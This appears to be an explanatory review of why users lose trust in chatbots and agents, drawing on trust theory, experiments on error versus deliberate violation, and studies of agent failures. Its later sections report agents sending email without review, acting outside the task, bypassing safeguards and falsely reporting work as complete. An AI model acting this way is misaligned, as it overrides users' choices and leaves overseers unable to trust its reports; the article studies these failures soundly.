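# User trust failures in deployed chatbots: hidden memory, privacy surprises, unauthorised actions and confident errors

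## What is trust in a chatbot, and in what ways does it fail?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product in which people converse with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Many chatbots can also work as agents, taking actions for the user such as sending email, editing files or spending money. The company that runs a chatbot, called its provider, sets the defaults, decides what data to keep and writes the rules on what the chatbot will and won't do. Users depend on correct answers, on the provider's handling of what they type, on an agent staying within the task they gave it, and on getting a reason when the chatbot refuses a request. Researchers discuss failures on all of these points as failures of trust.

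One user could experience all of these failures in an ordinary week. Suppose a woman runs a small catering firm and uses a chatbot for most of her paperwork. On Monday she asks when a tax return is due, and the chatbot, without hedging, gives a date that is two weeks too late. On Tuesday she asks for ideas for a staff dinner, and the reply takes into account an illness that she mentioned once in the spring and never meant the chatbot to remember. On Wednesday a customer sends her a link to a public web page that shows a conversation she had with the chatbot about her debts. On Thursday she asks for a draft reply to an angry supplier, and the chatbot, which has access to her mailbox, writes a good one and sends it. On Friday she asks for help with a letter to a former employee and gets a one-line refusal.

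The wrong date on Monday is the only factual error among these failures. It is confident misinformation, a false statement presented with more certainty than the system's accuracy warrants. The remark about her illness comes from memory, the information about a user that a chatbot keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. Both that remark and the public web page are privacy surprises, in which a person discovers that their personal information was kept, used or seen in a way they did not expect, whether or not the terms of service allowed it. The email is an unauthorised action, one outside what the user asked for or permitted, even if the supplier welcomed it. The refusal is an unexplained decision.

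### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The person who trusts therefore has something to lose and no guarantee against losing it. The caterer is in this position because she cannot inspect the provider's servers, and if she checked every date herself, she would have no need to ask.

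Trust in this sense requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they don't risk reporting problems. Similarly, a chatbot that stored every word would be perfectly predictable, but that alone wouldn't make users trust it.

Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice or continuing to use a product. Trust is an attitude, according to Lee and See, whose review *Trust in automation* (2004) carried the idea of trust over from people to machines. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a machine but lacks the time to switch it on. Mayer and colleagues point out that a lack of alternatives can also make people cooperate with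 someone they do not trust. In their model, a person compares the level of trust with the perceived risk of the situation, and takes the risk only if trust is greater. So the caterer might go on asking for recipes long after she has stopped asking about tax.

Steady user numbers after a scandal show that people still rely on a chatbot, but they are weak evidence that people trust it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations with language models show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. Questionnaires can measure trust but are weaker evidence of reliance, because a person can hold a high opinion of a chatbot without having assessed any single answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as accepting or rejecting particular pieces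 of advice.

Trust is an attitude towards a party, while trustworthiness is a property of that party, so each can exist without the other. Trust is also specific. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until somebody adds "to do what?" *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) builds its definition on this point. Under that definition, a person H trusts an AI model M with respect to a contract C when H perceives M as capable of keeping to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions, and there is no trust if H perceives no risk.

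A contract in this sense can be any explicit or implicit expectation about behaviour, and giving correct answers is only one example. Jacovi and colleagues draw others from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which treat accuracy, privacy, human oversight and transparency as separate requirements. The caterer's week involves all four. She has probably never put these expectations into words, and the terms of service may contradict some of them.

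A trust violation occurs when the system or its provider falls short of what the user expected. A provider can therefore violate trust while complying fully with its own terms. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues describe a life cycle in which trust forms, is violated and may then undergo repair. Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust through apology, explanation, correction, compensation or changed behaviour.

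### Ability, benevolence and integrity

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge trustworthiness on three grounds: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an excellent analyst with its figures but not with a meeting with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since few customers would credit a company with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at all costs.

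Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. After taking a risk and seeing how it turns out, a person revises her view of one or more of these qualities in the other party, and that determines how much she will trust next time. The damage from a bad outcome therefore depends partly on which of the three she blames.

Lee and See adapt ability, integrity and benevolence to machines as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the automation works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether someone is using it as intended. Lee and See sort the trust factors from earlier studies under these headings, putting openness, discreetness and confidentiality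 under process and loyalty under purpose. Secrecy therefore counts against a system even when its performance is excellent.

The wrong tax date belongs mainly under ability. But stating a guess as a certainty also looks like a failure of integrity, which for Mayer and colleagues includes agreement between a party's words and actions. The remark about the caterer's illness points to process, because she did not know how the product worked. It also points to purpose once she starts to wonder whom the record is for. The public web page is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on how it got there. If a software fault put it there, the provider was incompetent. If the provider built a sharing feature knowing that people would misread it, its benevolence and integrity come into question. The email was well written, but the caterer no longer decided what went out in her name. If the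 software simply took "draft" to mean "send", that is also a failure of ability.

The refusal gives her almost no basis for judging the chatbot. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager who makes a decision that seems inconsistent with earlier ones. Employees question the manager's integrity until they learn that the manager's superiors ordered the decision. A user who gets a refusal with no reason is in the same position as those employees before they learn about the order.

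Some philosophers would reject any talk of benevolence or integrity in software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's influential argument that trust can end in betrayal, whereas mere reliance can end only in disappointment. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed her. If a chatbot has no motives or commitments, the same seems to be true of its failures, which could disappoint users but not betray them.

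*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) collects several replies. One is that users often know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust. Another is that people can trust a machine in a derived sense, by trusting its designers. Lee and See had already observed that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The idea of derived trust fits privacy failures well, because people at a company decided what to keep and who could see it. It fits the email less well, because perhaps nobody at the provider wanted an agent to send it.

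### Model, product and company

If the intentions belong to a company, it matters which company, and users often can't tell. Manzini and colleagues separate trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developers, but concede that this is too simple, because one firm may build a product on another firm's model. My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for example, runs on OpenAI's GPT language models. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, treat trust in My AI as spread across the chatbot and the platform that hosts it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a "user-AI-developer triad", in which the developer's relationship with the user runs through the assistant.

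Users see one chat window, but the problems they meet there can have different sources. A wrong tax date probably comes from the model, while giving the software a memory and leaving it on is a product decision. A refusal could come from the model's training, a filter in the product or company policy, and the user would see the same text in each case. When survey respondents say they trust or distrust ChatGPT, they may be judging the model's accuracy, the app's settings or OpenAI's conduct.

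Confusing trust in the model, the product and the company can hide a problem as easily as exaggerate one. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Even if the model is skilled and the product works as intended, she has misjudged the company. Kox and colleagues give a case in which people do notice a problem. A security robot may patrol a car park well, but passers-by may still mistrust the robot, its developers and its operators because of its purpose.

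### Why more trust is not always better

In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for about 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use the accident to show that too much trust is itself a failure. They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which leads people to reject useful help. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Trust should also be specific, varying with how well each function works. A caterer with well-calibrated trust might accept the chatbot's menus, check its dates and avoid telling it about her debts.

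Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by asking whether the user's trust would change if the system were made worse at keeping to the contract. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the system happens to be trustworthy. The test matters for chatbots because fluent, friendly text can win people's trust without making the answers more accurate or the data safer.

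Misplaced trust is not always the user's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the other party is trustworthy. If the screen gave the caterer every reason to think her conversation was private, her trust was justified even though she was let down. Distrust can also harm people. Manzini and colleagues worry that people who reject assistants that would help them could lose out in education, at work or in access to public services, and that such distrust may be concentrated among groups that earlier technologies disadvantaged. The aim of much of this research is therefore warranted trust or appropriate reliance, rather than as much trust as a provider can get, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes in a discussion of health advice.

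### The claim about forgiveness

A testable hypothesis is that users forgive occasional errors more readily than hidden memory, privacy surprises or unauthorised actions. The usual reasoning, which appears in an excerpt that Macmillan published from Peter Kim's book on trust, is that people discount a single poor performance but give a single lapse in integrity heavy weight.

Forgiving a chatbot, in this claim, means keeping or recovering trust in it, so continued use is weak evidence of forgiveness. Any comparison also needs failures of similar seriousness, because comparing a wrong film title with a leaked medical history would show only that people mind large harms more than small ones. The word "occasional" matters too, since a chatbot that gets dates wrong every week gives its users good reason to doubt its ability. Even if the claim is true, it won't show that users react wisely, since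 someone who readily forgives a chatbot for a wrong drug dose may be trusting it too much.

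## Why might one hidden or deliberate act cost more trust than one mistake?

The idea that people excuse a poor performance more easily than a dishonest act goes back to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer. They proposed that when people infer someone's character from behaviour, they reason about skill and honesty in opposite ways. Most people believe that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They also believe that an honest person will avoid dishonesty in any situation, while a dishonest person may act either way, depending on what benefits them.

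*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) bases its argument about trust on how people judge skill and honesty. People treat a good performance as strong evidence of skill, because an unskilled person could not have managed it, and a bad performance as only weak evidence against skill, because skilled people also have bad days. A batter who hits one home run is therefore seen as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards. People judge honesty the opposite way. They give little weight to one honest act, since a dishonest person would do the same if somebody were watching, but a lot of weight to one dishonest act, because they assume an honest person would never have done it. An employee who steals once is therefore seen as an embezzler even if she never steals again.

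Psychologists call evidence diagnostic when it distinguishes one kind of person from another. The caterer can explain the wrong tax date as an occasional mistake by a good chatbot. If she found that the provider had kept the remark about her illness after promising not to, she would struggle to find an equally innocent explanation.

Later experiments by Reeder and other colleagues suggest that people do hold these beliefs about extreme cases, as described in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017). Participants thought that a very intelligent person could pass for an unintelligent one, but not the reverse. They also thought that, for a reward, a very dishonest person would be more likely to try to act honestly than a very honest person would be to try to act dishonestly.

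### One tax return, two explanations

Kim and colleagues tested the argument with a filmed job interview. In a pilot study, 71 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They learned that the candidate had allegedly filed a return in her last job that understated a client's capital gains. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose.

On a seven-point scale, the students' willingness to hire her fell more when the alleged cause was intent (from 4.84 to 2.00) than when it was ignorance (from 5.28 to 3.26). But their willingness to take risks with her, for instance by giving her a critical task without being able to monitor it, fell by 1.48 points in both groups. This second measure is closer to the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. Kim and colleagues tested whether each rating fell, but not whether it fell further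 in one group than in the other. The pilot is therefore mixed evidence that dishonesty reduces trust more than ignorance does.

A larger experiment in the same paper, with 444 students, shows that denying a mistake can make people doubt someone's honesty. The candidate either apologised or denied the accusation, and the state accountancy board then cleared her or found her guilty. When the board found her guilty of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied it. A candidate guilty of misfiling on purpose got about the same low rating. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, used the same kind of scenario with 189 students and concluded that being found guilty of an integrity violation is so damaging that even an excuse people doubt may be worth offering.

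Judgements about honesty can also affect judgements about skill. In the first of four experiments in *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026), participants came up with examples of moral and immoral behaviour, which they rated for ability, or of competent and incompetent behaviour, which they rated for morality. Immoral acts lowered ratings of ability more than incompetent acts lowered ratings of morality. A user who catches a provider hiding something might therefore doubt the chatbot's answers too, even though the answers have not changed.

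### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory makes the argument more precise. A person who sees new evidence should update the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the party is good ÷ probability of the evidence if it is bad)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the caterer initially puts the odds that her chatbot is competent at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A competent chatbot gets 95% of her questions right and an incompetent one gets 90%, so the incompetent one makes errors twice as often. One error therefore halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.056, so it takes about thirteen correct answers in a row to return to 9 to 1.

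She also starts at odds of 9 to 1 that the provider is honest, then discovers that it has secretly kept a conversation. If that discovery is thirty times as likely with a dishonest provider, the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, a probability of about 23%. Correct answers don't raise the odds again, because a dishonest provider can run an accurate chatbot. Days without another discovery raise them only slightly. If the daily chance of a discovery is 0.3% with a dishonest provider and 0.01% with an honest one, each day without a discovery multiplies the odds by about 1.003. She needs roughly 1,170 such days, more than three years, to get back to 9 to 1.

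A user's trust falls steeply when she discovers a hidden or deliberate act because such a discovery is much more likely with a dishonest provider than with an honest one. Her trust recovers slowly because these discoveries are rare with any provider, so she learns very little from a period without one. Better evidence would speed up the recovery. If an independent inspection were thirty times as likely to find nothing wrong at an honest provider as at a dishonest one, a single clean result would restore her original odds that the provider is honest.

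The example depends heavily on the figure of thirty. If many honest providers kept the same data because it was standard practice, the discovery might be only 1.5 times as likely with a dishonest one. The odds of honesty would then fall to 6 to 1, a smaller drop than the tax error caused. An absurd error that was twenty times as likely from an incompetent chatbot would cut the odds of competence to 0.45 to 1. The argument therefore applies to typical errors and deceptions, and can fail for particular ones.

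Rusconi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ordinary lapses reveal much about someone's character. They asked 48 Italian students how likely people with various traits were to act out of character. The students thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. Three further studies found the same pattern, including one that compared Italians with Americans. People therefore seem to expect moderate lapses from decent people. Rusconi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which bad acts outweighed good ones when they were extreme, like causing an accident and running away, but not when they were moderate, like pushing to the front of a queue. A vaguely worded memory setting is probably closer to the moderate acts than to the extreme ones.

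### Other reasons a hidden act may cost more

A hidden or deliberate act can also damage trust more than a mistake because it looks chosen. This part of the damage may have little to do with how much the act reveals about the company. *The Role Of Causal Attribution Dimensions In Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) uses a theory of how people explain events to argue that the effect on trust depends on whether the cause seems to lie within the party, whether the party could control it and whether it is likely to last. A company's decision to keep data scores high on all three, because somebody at the company made it, could have decided otherwise and will presumably leave the setting as it is until somebody objects.

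Users also cannot see a hidden act when it happens. The caterer can check other dates after finding a wrong one and estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, but she has no way to count hidden records after discovering one. Months without any sign of trouble used to reassure her a little, but she now knows that the chatbot could have been keeping hidden records all that time without her noticing.

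Some evidence suggests that people particularly dislike concealment. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave 498 people one of three stories about a robot and asked how far they approved of what it did, from -100 to +100. A cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a holiday rental scored -74.6. A robot that complained of soreness it could not feel scored -39.3. A care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon scored +22.7. However, the stories differ in more than concealment. The care robot's lie was kind, and the filming would have invaded the guest's privacy even if the robot had announced it.

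Concealment can also protect a provider, because a hidden act does not reduce trust until somebody discovers it. A company that hides its actions well may keep trust it does not deserve.

Many of these acts also cannot be undone. The caterer can correct the tax date before the deadline, but she can't make a stranger forget her debts or take back an email that the supplier has already read. Irreversibility may raise perceived risk more than it lowers trust. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, people compare trust with perceived risk before they act, so a user might stop sharing secrets without thinking any worse of the provider. Honest errors can be irreversible too, as with a wrong drug dose.

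Finally, some acts break a limit the user has set. The caterer asked for a draft, and another user might have switched memory off. A chatbot that makes a mistake within those limits may still be doing what the user wanted. Breaking them overrides the user's wishes even if the result is good, and if the instruction was clear, the provider can hardly claim not to have known what the user wanted.

These reasons often apply together, but not always. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident does something irreversible but not deliberate. A provider that openly announces an unpopular policy makes a deliberate choice but hides nothing. To find out which feature matters most, an experiment would have to vary each feature while holding the others fixed.

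### The same harm, by error or by choice

Kox and colleagues came close to such an experiment by varying only the explanation for a harm. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch and 22.6 years old on average, carried out two simulated military reconnaissance missions that resembled a first-person shooter game. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. After one successful warning, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no damage, but the experimenters meant it to startle the students and lower their trust.

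In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had knowingly taken the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Each student heard both explanations, one per mission, in varying order, and rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Explanation and quality rated | After the first success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
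|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before any explanation, the explosion damaged perceived ability the most. Explaining the error then repaired all three qualities, though ability stayed well below its starting level. Explaining the choice repaired only ability, while integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. The choice was not selfish, because it put the mission first. Kox and colleagues suggest that the students had assumed their partner would put their safety first, so the choice went against their expectations without breaking a promise.

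The result fits the argument, but the two explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly only in the error version, and that sounds like an apology. The partner also revealed its priorities only after the explosion, so the students may have been reacting partly to concealment. Soldiers, who are used to putting a mission first, might have judged the choice less harshly. Kox and colleagues consider the small sample the most serious limitation and advise caution about the overall pattern.

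The students also had to stay close to their partner throughout, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stopped following it. When asked whether they would take the same partner on another mission, their answers did not differ significantly between an error and a choice.

### Privacy violations by websites

In *The penalty for privacy violations* (2018), the business ethicist Kirsten Martin measured how privacy violations affect trust in websites. She used a factorial vignette survey, in which people rate many short scenarios whose details vary at random, to work out how much each detail matters. Reusing personal information for other purposes lowered trust in a website directly and also weakened the effect of the site's ability and integrity on trust. In the worked example, correct answers did nothing to restore belief in the provider's honesty. Martin's second effect is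 worse for the provider, because good performance now adds less to trust overall.

*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2019) gives evidence that people still have privacy expectations after they hand over their data, contrary to the common argument that they can't care much about privacy if they keep giving data away. In four surveys, each participant rated trust in forty imaginary websites from -100 to +100. Using data to tailor services, offer discounts or improve the site raised trust by between 6 and 14 points. Selling the data to a company that combines information from many sources lowered it by almost 50, as did using the data to target the person's friends.

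In some of the survey scenarios, an outsider exploited a flaw in the website and downloaded users' records. The site did not choose this, but it lowered trust by 48 points, about as much as selling the data did. When the same scenario could include both, the hack lowered trust slightly more, by 37 points against 31 for selling the data. This fits poorly with the claim that deliberate acts damage trust more than mistakes do. People seem to punish carelessness about as severely as a sale when both expose personal data.

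Martin then tested whether people would act on their distrust. In a trust game, 856 Americans recruited online received 30 cents per round, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passing tripled the money, and the partner could split the 90 cents equally or keep it all. Participants learned that the partner was a website whose designer had programmed its moves. When the website ran adverts without tracking its users, 73% passed the money, compared with 64% when it sold access to users' behaviour through an advertising network. Among people with moderate trust in websites generally, the first-round figures were 75% and 60%, while there was no gap among the most trusting.

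Privacy violations changed behaviour, but most people still took the risk. The game probably understates the effect of a privacy surprise, because the website had not mistreated the players themselves and they knew about its practices before deciding.

### Can software make a choice or lack integrity?

The students in the military simulation did not rate a robot's benevolence and integrity significantly differently from a human's. Kox and colleagues doubt that such ratings are valid for a robot, because some people may be judging its designers instead. Some students blamed the faulty sensor but not the partner that relied on it, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of its body.

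When a person is obviously behind a machine's deception, many people consider that person deceptive too. Of the 161 people who read about the filming robot in the study by Rosero and colleagues, 111 said the property's owner or manager had also been deceptive, and only 32 thought nobody else had. For the care robot's kind lie, however, almost four in five named only the robot.

The words "choice" and "integrity" still have their ordinary meaning when applied to the company, which makes public commitments about data and can keep or break them. With the caterer's email, the company made its choice earlier, when it let the agent send email without asking first. She can reasonably question that decision, but it may have been careless rather than dishonest.

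The argument from diagnostic evidence doesn't require intentions, only a lasting tendency that one act can reveal. An agent that has sent one unrequested email may well send another in similar circumstances. But the same reasoning makes a chatbot's errors look worse than a person's. People forgive a skilled colleague's mistake because she was tired or wasn't trying, and software is never tired or bored. If a chatbot gets a tax date wrong, it may give the same wrong date to thousands of other people.

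Some earlier research reviewed by Kox and colleagues suggests that people judge machines differently from humans. César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from experiments that we judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In another study, participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of benevolence or integrity. Kox and colleagues expected the same pattern but did not find it, possibly because both partners in their experiment were simple characters on a screen. If the earlier findings hold for chatbots, a wrong answer will reduce trust more than the argument about human character implies, and a hidden act will reduce it less, unless users blame the company.

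## Do people who use chatbots and agents judge failures this way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people's reactions to job candidates, websites and virtual soldiers. Two studies from 2026 come closer to the products people use. In one, students worked with a real agent, and in the other, experienced users rated many kinds of failure, from confident errors to leaks of personal information. Participants in both objected strongly to some kinds of overstepping. But neither study compared an error with an equally harmful unauthorised act, and several experiments with robots suggest that people mind incompetence at least as much as bad faith.

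### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The documents were invented, and the students knew that the one email they had to send would only reach a test account.

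After each task the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how successful it had been, how far they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. These are the average ratings:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
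| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, significantly less than with every other task except the schedule. They also wanted to be asked first far more than for any other task. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without showing them to the user, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. Most also thought the email itself was adequate or good. One wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided", but that sending the email unchecked might be risky.

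Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret: the user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation, not that it acted badly. They distinguish it from automation surprise, a term from aircraft cockpit research for operators' confusion when an automated system does something correct but unexpected. The students understood what the agent had done with the email, but they wanted to make the final decision themselves.

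In a milder case, eight students doing the scheduling task were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file on the computer as well as answering in the chat. The schedule was useful and the file did no damage, but the agent hadn't mentioned it. Average trust in that task was still 3.85, about the same as for the deadline search, so a small undisclosed action does not seem to have reduced trust much.

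The email may not have been unauthorised, since the written task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it in case a detail needed adding or removing. The caterer, who asked only for a draft, would have a stronger complaint. The study therefore shows that people can want a final check even on an action they requested, but not how they react when an agent ignores a limit they set.

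The email also had the lowest success rating, so part of the drop in trust may reflect a weaker result. But the students' wish to check results by hand did not differ significantly between tasks. If doubts about quality had been the main problem, they would presumably have wanted to check the email much more than the other results. With only 20 people, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

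Another limitation is that the only irreversible action tested was sending an email. The email could not be unsent, but it was also visible to someone else, a professor whose opinion mattered in the scenario. High stakes alone don't explain the result, because submitting the wrong assignment could have lowered a student's grade, yet the students rated that task much like the trivial ones. In that task, however, the agent only identified the right file, and the student had to submit it. Who takes the last step may matter most. Pochampally and colleagues say that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied reversibility and visibility independently. They also gave everyone the tasks in the same order, with the email always second.

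*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the last step matters. From 695 documented incidents, they conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much an agent does between the points where the user is involved, as well as on the underlying model. Their records don't measure how users felt.

None of the 20 students ruled out using the agent, though 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be more cautious than computer science students, which is plausible but untested. They also write that users often tolerated imperfect output but not unauthorised action. The study's design can't establish this, because no task made the agent give a confident wrong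 answer for comparison.

### Twenty-three kinds of failure

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors along with many other failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit forums about AI agents. They drafted a list of failures from a small sample of posts, used a language model to search larger samples for kinds they had missed, and then had the model label the whole collection. The final list had 23 categories, and the model labelled 4,367 posts as describing at least one failure.

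The most common complaint on Reddit was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere (15.4% of reported failures), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%). Doing work outside the task accounted for 7.5%, unwarranted confidence for 3.6% and exposure of information for 2.5%. These figures are a poor guide to what happens to users in general, because the forums are mostly about programming and people choose which annoyances to post about. When Mittal and colleagues later asked a separate group which failures they had experienced, the ranking had no detectable relationship to the one from Reddit.

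The list also leaves out most ordinary mistakes. Mittal and colleagues wanted to study agents' conduct, so they excluded failures of capability, such as not solving a coding problem. The closest category to a wrong answer is unwarranted confidence, which is the sort of error most likely to look like bad faith. The comparison would therefore leave out an agent that said it was unsure and then got something wrong.

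For the rating study, Mittal and colleagues recruited 73 people, most of whom used agents at least once a day. Almost half were software engineers and another third worked in research. Each person considered five of the 23 categories. For each category, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words adapted from real posts, then said whether they had ever experienced that kind of failure. Those who had were asked about their most recent experience, and the rest about an imagined one. They rated, from 1 to 5, how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

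Two categories scored as significantly more serious than the rest: security circumvention, in which an agent bypasses or disables a safeguard to get its work done (average 4.24), and exposure of information (4.14). The lowest averages were for agents that misdescribed their own tools (1.83) and agents that asked for permission when they didn't need it (1.93), so these users apparently consider an unnecessary question a small fault.

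Mittal and colleagues report a significant drop in people's willingness to delegate again for only one type of failure, security circumvention. Willingness averaged 2.14 after these failures, about 0.9 points below the other categories. They report no such effect for exposure of information, although participants judged it almost as serious. The difference could be real, since a person might take a leak very seriously and still find agents too useful to give up. It could also be chance, because only 14 people rated exposure and no category had more than 17 raters.

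### Confident errors, extra work and leaks compared

If the claim about forgiveness is right, people will judge leaks and unauthorised changes more harshly than confident errors. The ratings support at most half of this. Exposure of information was rated as more serious than other failures, but work outside the task and unwarranted confidence were not. Mittal and colleagues compared each category with all the others combined, so they did not test leaks directly against confident errors.

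The scenarios also differed in how much harm they described. In a published example of unwarranted confidence, an agent offers one command after another to repair a network connection, insisting each time that this one will work. The user loses some time, but none of the commands is dangerous. In an example of work outside the task, a user tells an agent to stay in one folder and it edits files elsewhere, but the user notices quickly and reverses the changes. In the example of exposure, someone asks for the text of a scanned contract and finds a stranger's full name, home address and phone number in the middle of it, and nobody can undo that disclosure. Participants may have rated the exposure as more serious because the harm was greater, and a confident error about a drug dose might have scored just as high.

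The scenario is also a slightly odd test of a privacy surprise, because the user sees a stranger's details rather than losing control of their own. They would still have good reason to wonder whether their contract might be shown to someone else.

Another problem is that participants mostly rated confident errors from memory and leaks from imagination. Thirteen of the 17 people who rated unwarranted confidence had experienced it, compared with one of the 14 who rated exposure. People judged failures more severely when they had not experienced them, by 0.60 points if they thought the failure could plausibly happen to them and by 0.84 if they didn't.

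By a rough calculation, imagination might account for about a third of the difference between exposure and the other categories. People who had not experienced the failure gave 93% of the ratings for exposure and about 47% of the ratings for everything else. Multiplying that gap of 46 percentage points by 0.60 and by 0.84 gives 0.3 to 0.4 points, while the average for exposure was 1.06 points above the other categories. Leaks would probably still look worse than the average failure, but by less than in the raw scores.

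### Failures that are hard to notice

Across the 23 categories, participants tended to judge failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice, with a correlation of -0.61. They rated bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking and falsely reporting that work was complete as both serious and hard to notice. This pattern is consistent with people disliking hidden acts partly because they can't tell how often they happen.

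But differences in experience could also explain the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible. So a category that few participants had experienced would tend to score high on seriousness and low on noticeability, even if nobody minded concealment itself. Mittal and colleagues also point out that some failures may seem rare because users never see them. A participant who reported no experience of a leak may have had one without finding out.

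Participants who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by almost a full point on the five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known pattern in risk research, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to the same danger learned from experience. The study can't show that experience made users more forgiving, because the researchers recruited people who regularly delegate to agents, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. The participants' own incidents may also have been milder than the ones in the scenarios.

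In their written answers, the most common long-term change people described was giving the agent better instructions. They tended to suggest restricting an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and checking by hand after it had misreported its work. One participant threw away an agent's unwanted changes and redid the repair alone, then rated the incident as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but now inspects every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues did not ask about trust, and a question about willingness to delegate would miss much of this loss of trust.

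### Do people forgive machines for errors?

Some older research casts doubt on the idea that people readily forgive a machine's mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could earn money by betting on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

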